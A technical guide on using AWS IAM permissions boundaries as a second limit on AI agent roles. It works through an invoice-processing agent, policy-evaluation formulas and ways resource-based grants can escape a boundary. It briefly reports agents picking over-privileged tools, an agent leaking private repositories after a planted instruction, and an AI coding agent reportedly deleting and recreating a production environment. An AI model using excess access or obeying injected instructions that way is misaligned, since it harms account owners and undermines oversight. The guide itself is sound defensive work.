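# Using IAM permissions boundaries as a second limit on AI agent roles in AWS

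## How AWS authorises an agent's request, and why one policy is a weak limit

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage, databases, computing power and AI models, which customers' programs use by sending requests to AWS. AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) service allows or refuses each request. Administrators control IAM with policies, which are documents that state who may do what to which resource. One kind of policy, the permissions boundary, limits what an identity may do, whatever its other policies allow.

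An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action. A company that runs one in its AWS account has to decide which actions to allow, and IAM offers several places to set that limit. Every team has to start with the policy that grants the agent its permissions, because the agent can do nothing without it, and many may be tempted to set no other limit.

For example, an agent in AWS account 111122223333 processes supplier invoices. Its job has only three steps. It reads each invoice from `invoices-in`, a bucket (a container for files) in the storage service S3. It then sends the text to one language model through Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models. Finally, it writes the supplier, amount and due date to `Invoices`, a table in the database service DynamoDB.

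### One request from start to finish

The agent works through a role named `agent-invoice`. A role is an AWS identity with its own permissions, and software takes it on to get temporary credentials. This role is also the agent's execution role, because the agent's hosting service runs the agent under it. Its unique identifier, or Amazon Resource Name (ARN), is `arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-invoice`. Buckets and tables also have ARNs.

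When there is work to do, the hosting service calls AssumeRole, an operation of AWS's Security Token Service. AWS checks the role's trust policy, which lists who may assume the role. If the hosting service is listed, AWS returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. These credentials expire after one hour by default and can last at most twelve hours.

A role session is one period in which software uses a role, and it has its own ARN, such as `arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/agent-invoice/run-0417`. The principal is the identity that makes a request. AWS specifies that when software uses a role, the principal is the role session. In some cases, the distinction between role and session changes what a boundary limits.

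Suppose the model now generates a request to open the file `inv-8841.pdf`. The agent's code passes the request to the AWS software development kit, which signs it with the secret key. AWS checks the signature to identify the session that sent the request, then assembles the request context. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, this context contains the action, the resource, the principal and its policies, data about the resource such as a table name or a tag, and environment data such as the IP address, the time and whether the connection used encryption.

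That list doesn't include the text of the invoice, the model's instructions or its reasons for opening the file. AWS therefore has the same information whether the agent opens a file to do its job or because a supplier hid an instruction in the previous invoice.

Last, AWS compares the request context with the policies that apply. If no statement allows the action, AWS refuses the request, which is called an implicit deny. A statement that forbids the action is an explicit deny, and it overrides any statement that allows it. AWS allows a request when some policy allows it, none forbids it, and any limiting policies in force, such as a permissions boundary, also allow it.

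The policy that lets the agent open its file fits on three lines of JSON, the text format in which AWS stores most policies:

```json
{"Version": "2012-10-17", "Statement": [{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices-in/*",
  "Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:SecureTransport": "true"}}}]}
```

`Effect` is either Allow or Deny. `Action` is the operation, in this case retrieving one file. `Resource` is what the operation may act on, and the asterisk matches any file name in the bucket. `Condition` is optional and limits when the statement applies. Here, the request must arrive over an encrypted connection. If it doesn't, AWS ignores the statement and, because no other statement allows the action, denies the request by default, which is called an implicit deny. The policy doesn't name a principal because a policy attached to a role applies to that role.

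These three lines stop the agent from deleting an invoice only by not allowing `s3:DeleteObject`. This is an implicit deny, which is easier to undo than an explicit one. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* describes a policy that allows every IAM action beginning with "Get" or "List" but explicitly denies those ending in "Report". If someone later attaches a second policy that grants access to the reports, the principal still cannot read them. But if someone attaches a second policy to `agent-invoice` that allows `s3:DeleteObject`, the implicit deny no longer applies, even though the first policy is unchanged.

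### The types of policy and who controls them

AWS distinguishes nine types of policy. Some grant permissions and others only limit them, and different people tend to write each type. The last column below shows a common division of labour in a company with a central cloud team. AWS does not prescribe this division, and in a small firm one person may control all nine types.

| Policy type | What it does | Who normally controls it |
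|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | It grants or denies actions to a user, group or role. | The team that builds the application |
| Resource-based policy | It says who may use a resource, such as a bucket. | The team that owns the resource |
| Permissions boundary | It limits the permissions of one user or role and grants none. | A security or platform team |
| Service control policy (SCP) | It limits what principals in a company's member accounts may do. | The administrators of AWS Organizations, the service that groups a company's accounts |
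| Resource control policy (RCP) | It limits how anyone may use the resources in those accounts. | The same administrators |
| Session policy | It limits a single role session. | Whoever writes the program that starts the session |
| VPC endpoint policy | It controls which principals and resources may use a private network route to an AWS service. | The network team |
| Access control list | It gives principals in other accounts access to a resource, in a format other than JSON. | The team that owns the resource |
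| Resource Access Manager share | It shares a resource with other accounts. | The team that owns the resource |

For the invoice agent, the application team writes an identity-based policy that allows `s3:GetObject` on the bucket, `dynamodb:PutItem` on the table and `bedrock:InvokeModel` on the one model. If nobody has set up any of the limiting policy types, this policy alone determines what the agent can do in the account, apart from any access that resource-based policies add.

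### What happens to a role's policy over time

That policy is enough when the team first writes it. It allows three actions on three resources, and a second limit with the same contents would not change any decision. The reason to add a second limit is that people change the policy later.

Administrators edit a policy mostly because something has stopped working. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) notes that users complain when a system refuses them but rarely notice when it allows too much, so administrators hear mainly about the first kind of mistake. The paper cites a study of real repairs to wrongly refused access, in which 38.1% of cases introduced a security misconfiguration. In its own trial, with 20 participants and five real cases, 44.0% of the repairs made without the paper's diagnostic tool were insecure.

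These cases came from web servers, databases and file systems, so the percentages do not carry over to IAM, but the way the misconfigurations arose probably does. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) attributes many of them to trial and error, which administrators resorted to because error messages gave too little information about what went wrong.

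The same thing could easily happen to `agent-invoice`. Suppose the finance department starts filing credit notes in a second bucket, and the agent's next request fails. The careful fix is to add one ARN to the policy, but an engineer in a hurry might replace `s3:GetObject` with `s3:*` and the bucket's name with an asterisk, which also clears the error. The agent could then delete any file in any bucket in the account, and no error message would reveal the excess access.

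Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, measured how common such excess is in AWS. They took 789 open-source applications for Lambda, the AWS service that runs short pieces of code on demand, and compared the permissions in each application's policies with the AWS calls in its source code. The policies of 47.7% of the applications granted more than the code needed. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. Wildcards caused much of this excess. 23.3% of the applications used them in actions and 79.8% in resources, and `s3:*` alone covers 106 actions.

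The figures may overstate how many permissions are surplus. An analysis of source code can miss a call and so count a necessary permission as surplus, though this one includes a correction for that. Public code on GitHub may also be sloppier than what companies run in production. Even so, measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a typical gap of 9 to 1.

A role's permissions can also widen without any action by the customer, because AWS itself updates the ready-made policies it maintains. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that in December 2021 AWS accidentally added `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read files, to a policy for its support service. AWS had intended that policy to give access only to metadata.

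Worse, some roles can change their own permissions. If `agent-invoice` can call `iam:PutRolePolicy` on its own ARN, the old policy limits the agent only until it writes itself a new one. An explicit deny in the same policy does not help, because an agent that can replace the policy can leave the deny out. An invoice agent does not need access to IAM, but an agent that deploys software may need to create roles and attach policies to them.

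Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 18.8% of the applications held privilege-escalation permissions they did not need. This category is wider than self-editing because it also includes permissions such as `sts:AssumeRole`, which can let software switch to a more powerful role. The researchers sorted permissions into the category by keyword, so the figure reflects possible routes to more power, not routes shown to work.

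### When the principal chooses its own calls

All of this applies to ordinary software too, but an ordinary program's requests to AWS are more or less fixed in its code, which is why Yeboah-Duako and Datta could work out the necessary permissions by reading it. Much less of what an agent will request can be read from its code. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) observes that agents put their control flow together at run time, from a context that mixes instructions with external material, and that the plan is often incomplete when someone has to grant the authority. A team that cannot foresee an agent's calls will be inclined to grant it broad permissions.

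Unneeded permissions are also a bigger problem for an agent than for an ordinary program, where they mostly go unused until an attacker breaks in. An agent can choose to use them at any step, and there is evidence that agents do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could each complete it, three of which had more privilege than the task required. Six of the models used one of these three in more than 30% of tasks while a sufficient, less privileged tool was still untried. The most careful models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in less than 10% of tasks.

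GPT-5.2 turned to powerful tools more often after weaker ones failed. It went straight to a powerful tool in 5 tasks, but used one after trying one weaker tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. The failures were temporary faults such as connection errors, so the experiment does not show how an agent responds when IAM denies its request. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark that also involves no attacker, similarly found that models chose a broader tool because a narrow one lacked some optional feature.

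Showing an agent how much privilege each tool carries reduces its use of powerful tools but doesn't prevent it. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models with a privilege label on every tool. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. In the best configuration, which combined the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege, the share of tasks that the agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In almost half the tasks, it still used one or failed to finish. These results support the researchers' view that visible privilege can supplement enforcement but not replace it.

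Outsiders can also influence the agent's choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a report of an agent that published its user's private code repositories after reading a malicious instruction in a public one. The invoice agent faces a similar risk because it reads documents from strangers. Requiring a person to approve each step could help, but the same paper cites one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those prompts were no doubt harmless, but people who approve nearly every prompt may start to do so without thinking.

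Speed also makes an agent's mistakes more harmful, because an agent can send its next request as soon as the last one returns, and AWS evaluates each request separately. A person who deletes the wrong file may notice and stop, but an agent with a mistaken plan and permission to delete can empty a bucket before anyone checks the log, and well before its one-hour credentials expire.

### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

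A dispute between Amazon and the *Financial Times* shows how an agent's permissions can matter. In February 2026 the newspaper reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed in mid-December. The newspaper said that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which would normally have been required.

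Amazon rejected this account in a public reply. It blamed the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 Regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. It had told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. After the incident, Amazon required peer review for access to production systems.

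The newspaper and Amazon disagree about whether to blame the agent, but hardly at all about the permissions. If Kiro deleted the environment, as the newspaper reports, then the permissions in force allowed the deletion. Amazon says those permissions were broader than people at the company believed, which tends to happen to a role's policy over time. Amazon's point that a human could have made the same mistake is fair, and it is a reason to put a firmer limit on roles in general, whether people or agents use them.

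A permissions boundary might not have prevented the interruption. Amazon has not published the role's policies, and outsiders cannot tell whether the role already had a boundary. If the engineer's ordinary work included deleting environments, a boundary designed to fit that work would have allowed the deletion.

A second limit can keep an error in the first from taking full effect. Suppose a security team has set a boundary on `agent-invoice` that allows only the agent's three actions on its three resources. The hurried edit to `s3:*` then gives the agent no additional access, because the boundary does not allow the extra actions. The drawback is delay, since the agent also cannot access the credit notes until someone asks the security team to allow the second bucket.

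The benefit depends on controlling edits to the policy and the boundary separately. If the application team can edit both, it will probably widen them together, and if the agent can edit the boundary, the boundary gives no more protection than the policy. A boundary also doesn't check whether an allowed call is correct, so an agent with permission to write to the `Invoices` table can still write the wrong amount there.

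## What a permissions boundary limits, and what it does not

A permissions boundary does not grant any permissions. In the simplest case, where only identity-based policies and a boundary apply to a role, the role can perform an action only if both allow it and neither explicitly denies it.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of Shirley, an IAM user (an identity with long-term credentials, usually for one person). Her boundary allows every action in S3, in the monitoring service CloudWatch and in EC2, which rents out virtual servers. Her only identity-based policy allows `iam:CreateUser`. Shirley cannot create a user, because her boundary doesn't allow it, and she cannot open a file in S3, because no policy grants her that. The two policies have no action in common, so she can't do anything until an administrator grants her something within the boundary or adds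 `iam:CreateUser` to the boundary.

Usually the two overlap in part. In another example from the same document, an administrator called Zhang has a policy and a boundary that differ from service to service:

| Service | Zhang's policy allows | His boundary allows | Zhang can perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | Every action | Some actions | The actions in the boundary |
| CloudWatch | Five actions | Every action | The five actions in the policy |
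| S3 | Listing one bucket | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose the invoice agent has a boundary that allows only its three actions on its three resources. An engineer trying to end an outage then attaches AdministratorAccess, a ready-made AWS policy that allows every action on every resource, to `agent-invoice`. The agent can still do only its three things. If it tries to delete an invoice, read another bucket or rewrite its own policy with `iam:PutRolePolicy`, AWS refuses, because the boundary doesn't allow any of these.

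How much harm a bad edit to the role's policies can do depends on what the boundary allows. If the security team had allowed `s3:*` on every bucket so that several agents could share one boundary, the invoice agent could use AdministratorAccess to delete every file in the account.

The boundary also leaves the bad edit in place, with AdministratorAccess still attached to the role. If someone later removes the boundary, perhaps while debugging a different error, the agent gets full access to the account. A team that relies on a boundary still has to find and correct excessive policies on the role.

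### The full rule as a formula

The other policy types are easier to follow if one thinks of each as a set of requests, where a request is one action on one resource in particular circumstances. Let `I` be the requests that the role's identity-based policies allow, `B` those that the boundary allows, and `D` those that any applicable policy explicitly denies. The agent's effective permissions, `E`, are then:

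```text
E = (I ∩ B) − D
```

The sign ∩ keeps only the requests that are in both sets, and the minus sign removes those in `D`.

If the program that starts the session passes a session policy, and `S` is the set of requests that this policy allows, the rule becomes:

```text
E = (I ∩ B ∩ S) − D
```

If the program passes no session policy, `S` contains every request and so has no effect. The same is true of `B` if the role has no boundary.

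Two more sets come from AWS Organizations. Let `P` be the requests that the service control policies (SCPs) allow the account's principals to make, and `R` those that the resource control policies (RCPs) allow on the account's resources:

```text
E = (I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ P ∩ R) − D
```

In practice, `R` contains every request. When a company turns on RCPs, AWS attaches a policy called RCPFullAWSAccess that allows everything, and nobody can detach it. An RCP can therefore limit access only through explicit denies, which are already in `D`. Unlike an RCP, an SCP can also limit access by omitting an action from the ones it allows.

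Resource-based policies can grant permissions, so they enlarge the result. Their effect depends on whom the policy names. Let `G_role` be the requests that a resource-based policy allows to the role's ARN, and `G_session` those that it allows directly to the role session. With ∪ for requests that are in either set, the full rule is:

```text
E = ((((I ∪ G_role) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ G_session) ∩ P ∩ R) − D
```

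When a role session requests access to a resource in its own account, the permissions boundary and the session policy both limit what a resource-based policy grants to the role's ARN. Neither limits what the policy grants directly to the session's ARN, unless it contains an explicit deny. SCPs and RCPs limit both kinds of grant.

The formula needs a correction for IAM roles and for encryption keys in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). An identity-based policy alone is not enough for these resources, because the role's trust policy or the key's policy must allow access. A role with AdministratorAccess still cannot use a key if the key's policy gives it no access.

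### Checking the formula against AWS's evaluation order

AWS's *How Amazon enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access* sets out the order in which AWS checks a request:

1. AWS looks for an explicit deny in all the policies that apply, and refuses the request if it finds one (`D`).
2. It refuses the request if the RCPs don't allow it (`R`).
3. It refuses the request if the SCPs don't allow it (`P`).
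4. It checks the resource-based policies. A grant made directly to the session can settle the matter here, and AWS then allows the request (`G_session`).
5. It refuses the request if no identity-based policy allows it (`I`).
6. It refuses the request if the role has a boundary that doesn't allow it (`B`).
7. It refuses the request if the session has a session policy that doesn't allow it (`S`).

When the agent with AdministratorAccess asks to delete `inv-8841.pdf`, the request passes the first three steps, assuming no organisation-wide policy blocks it. The bucket has no policy, so step 4 changes nothing. AdministratorAccess allows the request at step 5, but the boundary blocks it at step 6. The formula also gives a denial. If a bucket policy granted the deletion directly to the agent's session, the formula would still give a denial, but AWS would allow the request at step 4, before checking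 the boundary.

The list and the formula seem to conflict on grants to the role's ARN. Under a literal reading of step 5, AWS would refuse any request that no identity-based policy allows, even if a bucket policy named the role. But AWS states in the same document that for most resources an Allow in either an identity-based or a resource-based policy is enough, and the formula follows that statement.

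*Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* (2022), by the security company Tenable, reports on a conference talk by two AWS employees, Matt Luttrell and Dan Peebles. According to the article, AWS's well-known flow chart does not fully represent how IAM evaluates permissions. In the speakers' model, AWS considers the account, the role and the session in turn, as separate principals. When a resource-based policy grants access to one of them, the request needs further permission only from the policies that come after that principal. A grant to the role needs no permission from the identity-based policies, but the boundary and the session policy must still allow the request. A grant to the session needs no permission from any of the three.

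### Resource-based grants within one account

Suppose account 111122223333 also has a bucket called `payroll`, which neither the agent's policy nor its boundary mentions. A finance engineer edits the bucket's policy to try to give the agent read access to its files. Whether this works depends on the policy's `Principal` element, which names the identity that receives the permission.

| `Principal` in the bucket policy | Must an identity-based policy also allow the request? | Must the boundary also allow it? | Can the agent read `payroll`? |
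|---|---|---|---|
| The account's ARN | Yes | Yes | No |
| The role's ARN | No | Yes | No |
| The account's ARN, with a condition that the role is `agent-invoice` | Yes | Yes | No |
| The role session's ARN | No | No | Yes |
| `*` (everyone), with a condition that the role is `agent-invoice` | No | No | Yes |

The account's ARN, which ends in `:root`, refers to the whole account and not just the root user, the identity with full access that comes with every account.

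A grant to a session works because the session is the principal that makes the request. Such grants are awkward to use because AWS doesn't accept a wildcard for part of an ARN in the `Principal` element. A grant to `assumed-role/agent-invoice/run-0417` covers only sessions named `run-0417`, so it won't cover the next run if the agent's hosting service chooses a new name each time, and it will cover every run if the service always uses that name. AWS recommends specifying roles instead of sessions wherever possible.

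The wildcard with a condition is probably the more common way for a grant to escape the boundary, because an engineer can have a good reason to write it:

```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Principal": {"AWS": "*"}, "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::payroll/*",
  "Condition": {"ArnEquals":
    {"aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-invoice"}}}
```

When a policy names a role in its `Principal` element, AWS stores the role's internal identifier. If someone deletes the role and re-creates it under the same name, the new role has a different identifier and the grant stops working. The condition key `aws:PrincipalArn` compares the ARN instead, so the grant keeps working. An engineer whose deployment tool often re-creates roles may well prefer it.

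The asterisk matches every principal, including the session, so the boundary no longer limits the grant. To keep both the condition and the boundary's protection, the engineer can replace the asterisk with `arn:aws:iam::111122223333:root`. The agent then also needs permission from its identity-based policy and its boundary.

AWS writes some grants of this kind itself. Tenable reproduces the policy on the AWS managed encryption key for Lambda. The policy uses an asterisk as the principal and lets every principal in the account encrypt and decrypt with the key, as long as the request comes through Lambda. Principals with no KMS permissions of their own can therefore use the key. By the same rule, a boundary that leaves out KMS would not stop them.

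### Why an explicit deny in the boundary is stronger

If the security team adds a statement to the agent's boundary that explicitly denies `s3:GetObject` on `payroll`, the agent cannot read the files under any of the five bucket policies, because AWS checks for explicit denies before it considers any grant.

AWS shows the difference with another user, Nikhil. His boundary allows actions in S3 and four other services, and explicitly denies everything on a bucket called `logs`. It has no statement about Secrets Manager, the AWS service that stores passwords and keys. If someone edits the policy on `logs` to let Nikhil put a file there, he still cannot. But if the policy on a secret allows him to call `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue`, he can retrieve and decrypt the secret, even though his boundary doesn't allow that action.

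The second half of this example does not apply directly to an agent. Nikhil is an IAM user, and AWS treats a grant to a user's ARN much as it treats a grant to a role session. If the secret's policy instead named the ARN of the `agent-invoice` role, the agent could not read the secret, because a grant to a role's ARN needs an Allow in the boundary.

AWS's documentation can mislead readers about resource-based policies that grant access to a role's ARN. Its explanation of the Nikhil example says that implicit denies in boundaries do not limit resource-based policies, and AWS's *PutRolePermissionsBoundary*, which describes the operation that sets a role's boundary, has a similarly general statement. Both are too broad, because a grant to a role's ARN requires an explicit Allow in the boundary. AWS specifies this where it treats the cases separately, and Luttrell and Peebles's model agrees.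 An engineer who relies on the general statement will at worst be puzzled when a bucket policy has no effect. It is dangerous, however, to assume that a boundary limits every resource-based grant.

If the agent must never reach certain data, an explicit deny in the boundary is safer than leaving the action out.

### Requests to resources in another account

Grants from other accounts cannot bypass the boundary in this way. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* explains that AWS evaluates a cross-account request twice. It checks the identity-based policy and anything that limits it, including the boundary, in the principal's account, then checks the resource-based policy and anything that limits that policy in the resource's account. AWS allows the request only if both evaluations allow it.

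In AWS's example, a developer called Carlos has a role in one account with permission to work with files in a production bucket in another. His identity-based policy denies him access to every bucket with "log" in its name. When he tries to save a file to the production logs bucket by mistake, AWS denies the request when it evaluates the policies in his own account. He can save the file to the production bucket because his policy and the bucket's policy both allow it, but he can't delete a file there because only his own policy allows that.

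In the terms of the formula, with `G` for whatever the other account's resource-based policy grants:

```text
E = ((I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ P) ∩ (G ∩ R)) − D
```

Here `P` belongs to the agent's account and `R` to the resource's account. The formula now has a single `G` because, according to Tenable, a cross-account request must pass every check in both accounts, whichever principal the policy names.

So if a supplier shares a bucket from its own account, the agent cannot read it until the boundary allows the action, even if the bucket policy names the exact session `agent-invoice/run-0417`. If the finance department's second bucket, which holds credit notes, were in another account, the agent would also need a change to the boundary to read it, however the bucket's owners wrote the policy.

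All of this applies when the agent sends the request under `agent-invoice`. If the agent first assumes a role in the other account, that role's policies and boundary apply instead.

### Whether the limit "can't be exceeded"

In its guidance for agent builders, AWS recommends a permissions boundary on every agent role. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* describes the boundary as a ceiling that "can't be exceeded even if the agent's policies are modified".

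A permissions boundary limits what the identity-based policies on an agent's role can grant. Even AdministratorAccess gave the invoice agent nothing beyond its boundary. But the boundary does not limit everything the agent can do in AWS. A bucket policy that named the agent's session could let it read `payroll` without any change to the boundary.

*When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries*, an earlier post on AWS's security blog, makes the more careful claim that nobody can exceed the boundary by means of "some other policy attached to the role". This doesn't cover a bucket policy, which is attached to the bucket.

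A permissions boundary limits what an agent's role can do through its identity-based policies and through resource-based policies that grant access to the role's ARN. A resource-based policy in the same account that grants access to the agent's session, or to everyone, can take the agent beyond the boundary unless the boundary explicitly denies the action. The boundary limits only requests that the agent makes under that role, and only while nobody changes or removes the boundary.

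How much the exception matters depends on who can edit resource-based policies. The invoice agent can't edit them because its boundary doesn't allow `s3:PutBucketPolicy` or any similar action, so someone else would have to write the grant. Someone could still do this by accident, especially with the wildcard version. The risk is greater for an agent that manages infrastructure. If its boundary lets it edit a secret's policy but not read the secret, the agent could name its own session in the policy and then read the secret.

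SCPs help here because they limit permissions from resource-based policies as well as identity-based ones. If an SCP doesn't allow the account's principals to read secrets, the agent can't read them even if a resource-based policy grants its session access. But an SCP applies to at least a whole account, so unless a company writes exceptions, it can use an SCP this way only for actions that no other principal there needs.

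### How `NotPrincipal` can lock the agent out

A boundary can also block access the agent was meant to have if a resource-based policy uses the `NotPrincipal` element to deny an action to everyone except the principals it lists. For example, the owner of `invoices-in` might have used `NotPrincipal` to stop anyone but `agent-invoice` from reading invoices.

AWS warns that a `Deny` statement with `NotPrincipal` always denies a user or role that has a permissions boundary, even if the statement lists that user or role as an exception. The invoice agent could therefore lose access to every invoice when the security team sets its boundary. The role's policy and the boundary both allow the agent to read the bucket, so the team would not find the cause in either one.

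The model from Luttrell and Peebles's talk explains why. When a role has a boundary, AWS evaluates the boundary against an additional, internal principal, which Tenable calls the boundary principal. No policy can name this principal, so the bucket's owner cannot add it to the list of exceptions. The deny therefore always applies to it, even if the owner lists the account, the role and the session together.

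AWS recommends a `Deny` statement that applies to everyone, with a condition that exempts the role:

```json
{"Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices-in/*",
  "Condition": {"ArnNotEquals":
    {"aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-invoice"}}}
```

The asterisk does no harm here because the statement only denies access. But the statement also denies access to everyone else, including auditors and administrators who might need to open an invoice, so the bucket's owner has to add their roles to the condition too.

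Before setting a boundary on an existing role, a team should search for `NotPrincipal` in the policies of every resource the agent uses and every private network endpoint it connects through. The team can skip identity-based policies, role trust policies, SCPs and RCPs, because AWS doesn't support `NotPrincipal` in them. If the team misses a use of `NotPrincipal`, the agent may lose access but won't gain any.

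### Which principals can have a boundary, and how many

AWS supports boundaries on IAM users and roles, but not on groups. A role's boundary applies to all its sessions, because AWS checks the role behind the session. The root user cannot have a boundary, although SCPs limit that user in member accounts.

Service-linked roles cannot have a permissions boundary either. Each belongs to a single AWS service, and only that service can change it. An execution role that a customer creates for an agent, such as `agent-invoice`, is an ordinary role and can have a boundary. A company choosing a hosting service for its agents should still check which kind of role the agents' requests will come from.

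Each user or role can have only one permissions boundary. An administrator sets it by giving AWS the ARN of a managed policy, which is a standalone policy that several roles can share. The policy can be the company's own or one maintained by AWS, which AWS can change without the company's approval. If two teams want to limit the same agent, they have to combine their rules in one policy or put one team's rules in another type of policy.

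The policies that grant a role's permissions can be much longer in total than its boundary. In August, AWS (2026) raised the default limit on managed policies per role from 10 to 20, and a customer can request up to 25. Older guidance, including AWS's blog post on boundaries, still gives the limit as 10. Each managed policy can have up to 6,144 characters, not counting white space. A role can therefore have up to 122,880 characters of managed policies by default, while its boundary must fit in 6,144.

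The invoice agent's three actions fit easily within the policy size limit. An agent with a wider job may need wildcards in its boundary to stay within that limit, and each wildcard increases what the agent could do if someone attached AdministratorAccess to its role.

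## Writing a boundary for an agent role

A security team can write a boundary for an agent in five steps: list everything the agent's job could need, collect logs of what it has used, choose a form for the policy, add explicit denies, and attach the policy to the role as its boundary. The list and the logs will often differ, and when they do, the boundary should normally follow the list.

### Listing what the job could ever need

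The invoice agent currently needs three actions: `s3:GetObject`, `dynamodb:PutItem` and `bedrock:InvokeModel`. The finance department can probably name tasks that require more if the team asks about a whole year instead of a normal day. For example, suppliers sometimes reissue an invoice with a corrected amount, so the agent may need to look up the record with `dynamodb:GetItem` and change it with `dynamodb:UpdateItem`. If the company encrypts the bucket with its own KMS key, the agent also needs `kms:Decrypt` to open a file.

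The team should also list what the agent must never do, because these entries will become explicit denies. For the invoice agent, the list includes deleting or overwriting an invoice, reading `payroll` and changing anything in IAM.

The hosting service runs the agent under `agent-invoice`, so the role may also need permission to fetch the agent's program and write its logs. These permissions are easy to forget when writing the boundary because they have nothing to do with invoices.

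If an agent works for one employee, that person's permissions are a sensible upper limit. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that such an agent should have no more than the employee's permissions, and that he expects many jobs to need fewer.

### Collecting what the agent has used

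CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs activity in an account, can help the team check its list. IAM Access Analyzer turns these logs into a draft policy, in a process that AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes:

1. An administrator selects the role, a period of up to 90 days and the CloudTrail trail that holds the logs.
2. Access Analyzer looks for the services and actions that the role used in that period.
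3. It produces a policy template. For some services the template lists the actions, and for others it names only the service, so the administrator has to add the actions.
4. The administrator replaces the template's placeholder ARNs with real ones and saves the result as a managed policy.

IAM Access Analyzer's policy generation could identify actions in more than 200 services by November 2023, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation now extends coverage* (2023). But it would help little with the invoice agent, because it does not identify individual actions from data events. CloudTrail distinguishes these events, such as reading a file in a bucket, from management events, such as creating the bucket. Opening an invoice and writing a record to a DynamoDB table are both data events, so the draft policy might show that the agent used S3 and DynamoDB, but not that it only read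 files and only wrote records.

A draft can also include actions the agent doesn't need, because Access Analyzer reviews refused requests too. Suppose a malicious invoice leads the agent to request a password from Secrets Manager. AWS refuses the request, but `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` may still appear in the draft. The team should check every action in the draft against the job list before allowing it.

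Logs are especially likely to miss rare but legitimate calls. A task that finance runs once a year falls outside a 90-day log window for about nine months of the year. If the team wrote the boundary from the logs during those months, the agent would fail at that task. A new model may also make a legitimate call that its predecessor never made.

AWS's guidance for agent builders recommends generating policies from usage data and reviewing them every quarter. That suits the role's own policy, which the application team can quickly correct. The boundary should still include a permission needed for an annual task, even if three of the year's four reviews find it unused.

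Some further gaps matter more for agents that manage infrastructure, or in large companies:

- CloudTrail does not track `iam:PassRole`, which lets a principal assign a role to an AWS service, so the draft for a deployment agent will lack it.
- Access Analyzer cannot use the trails that AWS Control Tower, a service for managing many accounts, creates.
- If a draft exceeds 6,144 characters, Access Analyzer splits it into several policies, and a role can have only one boundary.

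IAM Policy Autopilot, an open-source AWS tool, instead drafts policies from an application's code (S&P Global, 2026). It can find a call the agent has not made yet, as long as the call is in the code. It is less useful for an agent whose model writes its own commands.

### Choosing the form

A boundary can allow whole services, allow everything and deny the dangerous parts, or allow particular actions and add deny statements. The table compares these forms for requests within one account.

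| Form | When AWS adds a new action | How long the policy grows | Effect on grants in resource-based policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed services | The boundary allows the action if it belongs to a listed service. | It needs one short entry per service. | Grants to the role's ARN work in the listed services. Grants to the session work in every service. |
| Everything allowed, with denies | The boundary allows the action until someone denies it. | It starts short and grows with each risk the team discovers. | All grants work except where a deny applies. |
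| Allowed actions, with denies | The boundary doesn't allow the action until someone adds it. | It grows with the job and may approach the size limit. | Grants to the role's ARN work only for the listed actions. Grants to the session work except where a deny applies. |

A boundary that allows whole services suits people whose work varies from day to day. In AWS's example, Nikhil's boundary does this with one statement that allows every action in S3, CloudWatch, EC2 and DynamoDB. With a similar boundary, one bad policy edit could let the invoice agent delete every DynamoDB table in the account.

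Allowing everything and adding denies works only if the team can predict every danger, including those in services AWS has not released yet. Sonrai Security's *Feb Recap* (2026), a monthly review of new AWS permissions, points to new privileged actions related to customising AI models. Sonrai has an interest in making such actions sound alarming, but a boundary that allows everything would not have blocked them until someone added a deny.

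A policy that AWS maintains makes an unstable boundary, because each new version could change what the boundary allows. AWS created the managed policy *BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess* in July 2025, and by February 2026 it had reached version 15, a rate of about one new version every two weeks.

For an agent with a defined job, the best boundary lists the allowed actions and includes explicit denies. If AWS adds a new S3 action, no policy attached to the role can give it to the agent until the security team adds it to the boundary. The disadvantage is that a long list may not fit within the 6,144-character policy limit, which AWS does not raise.

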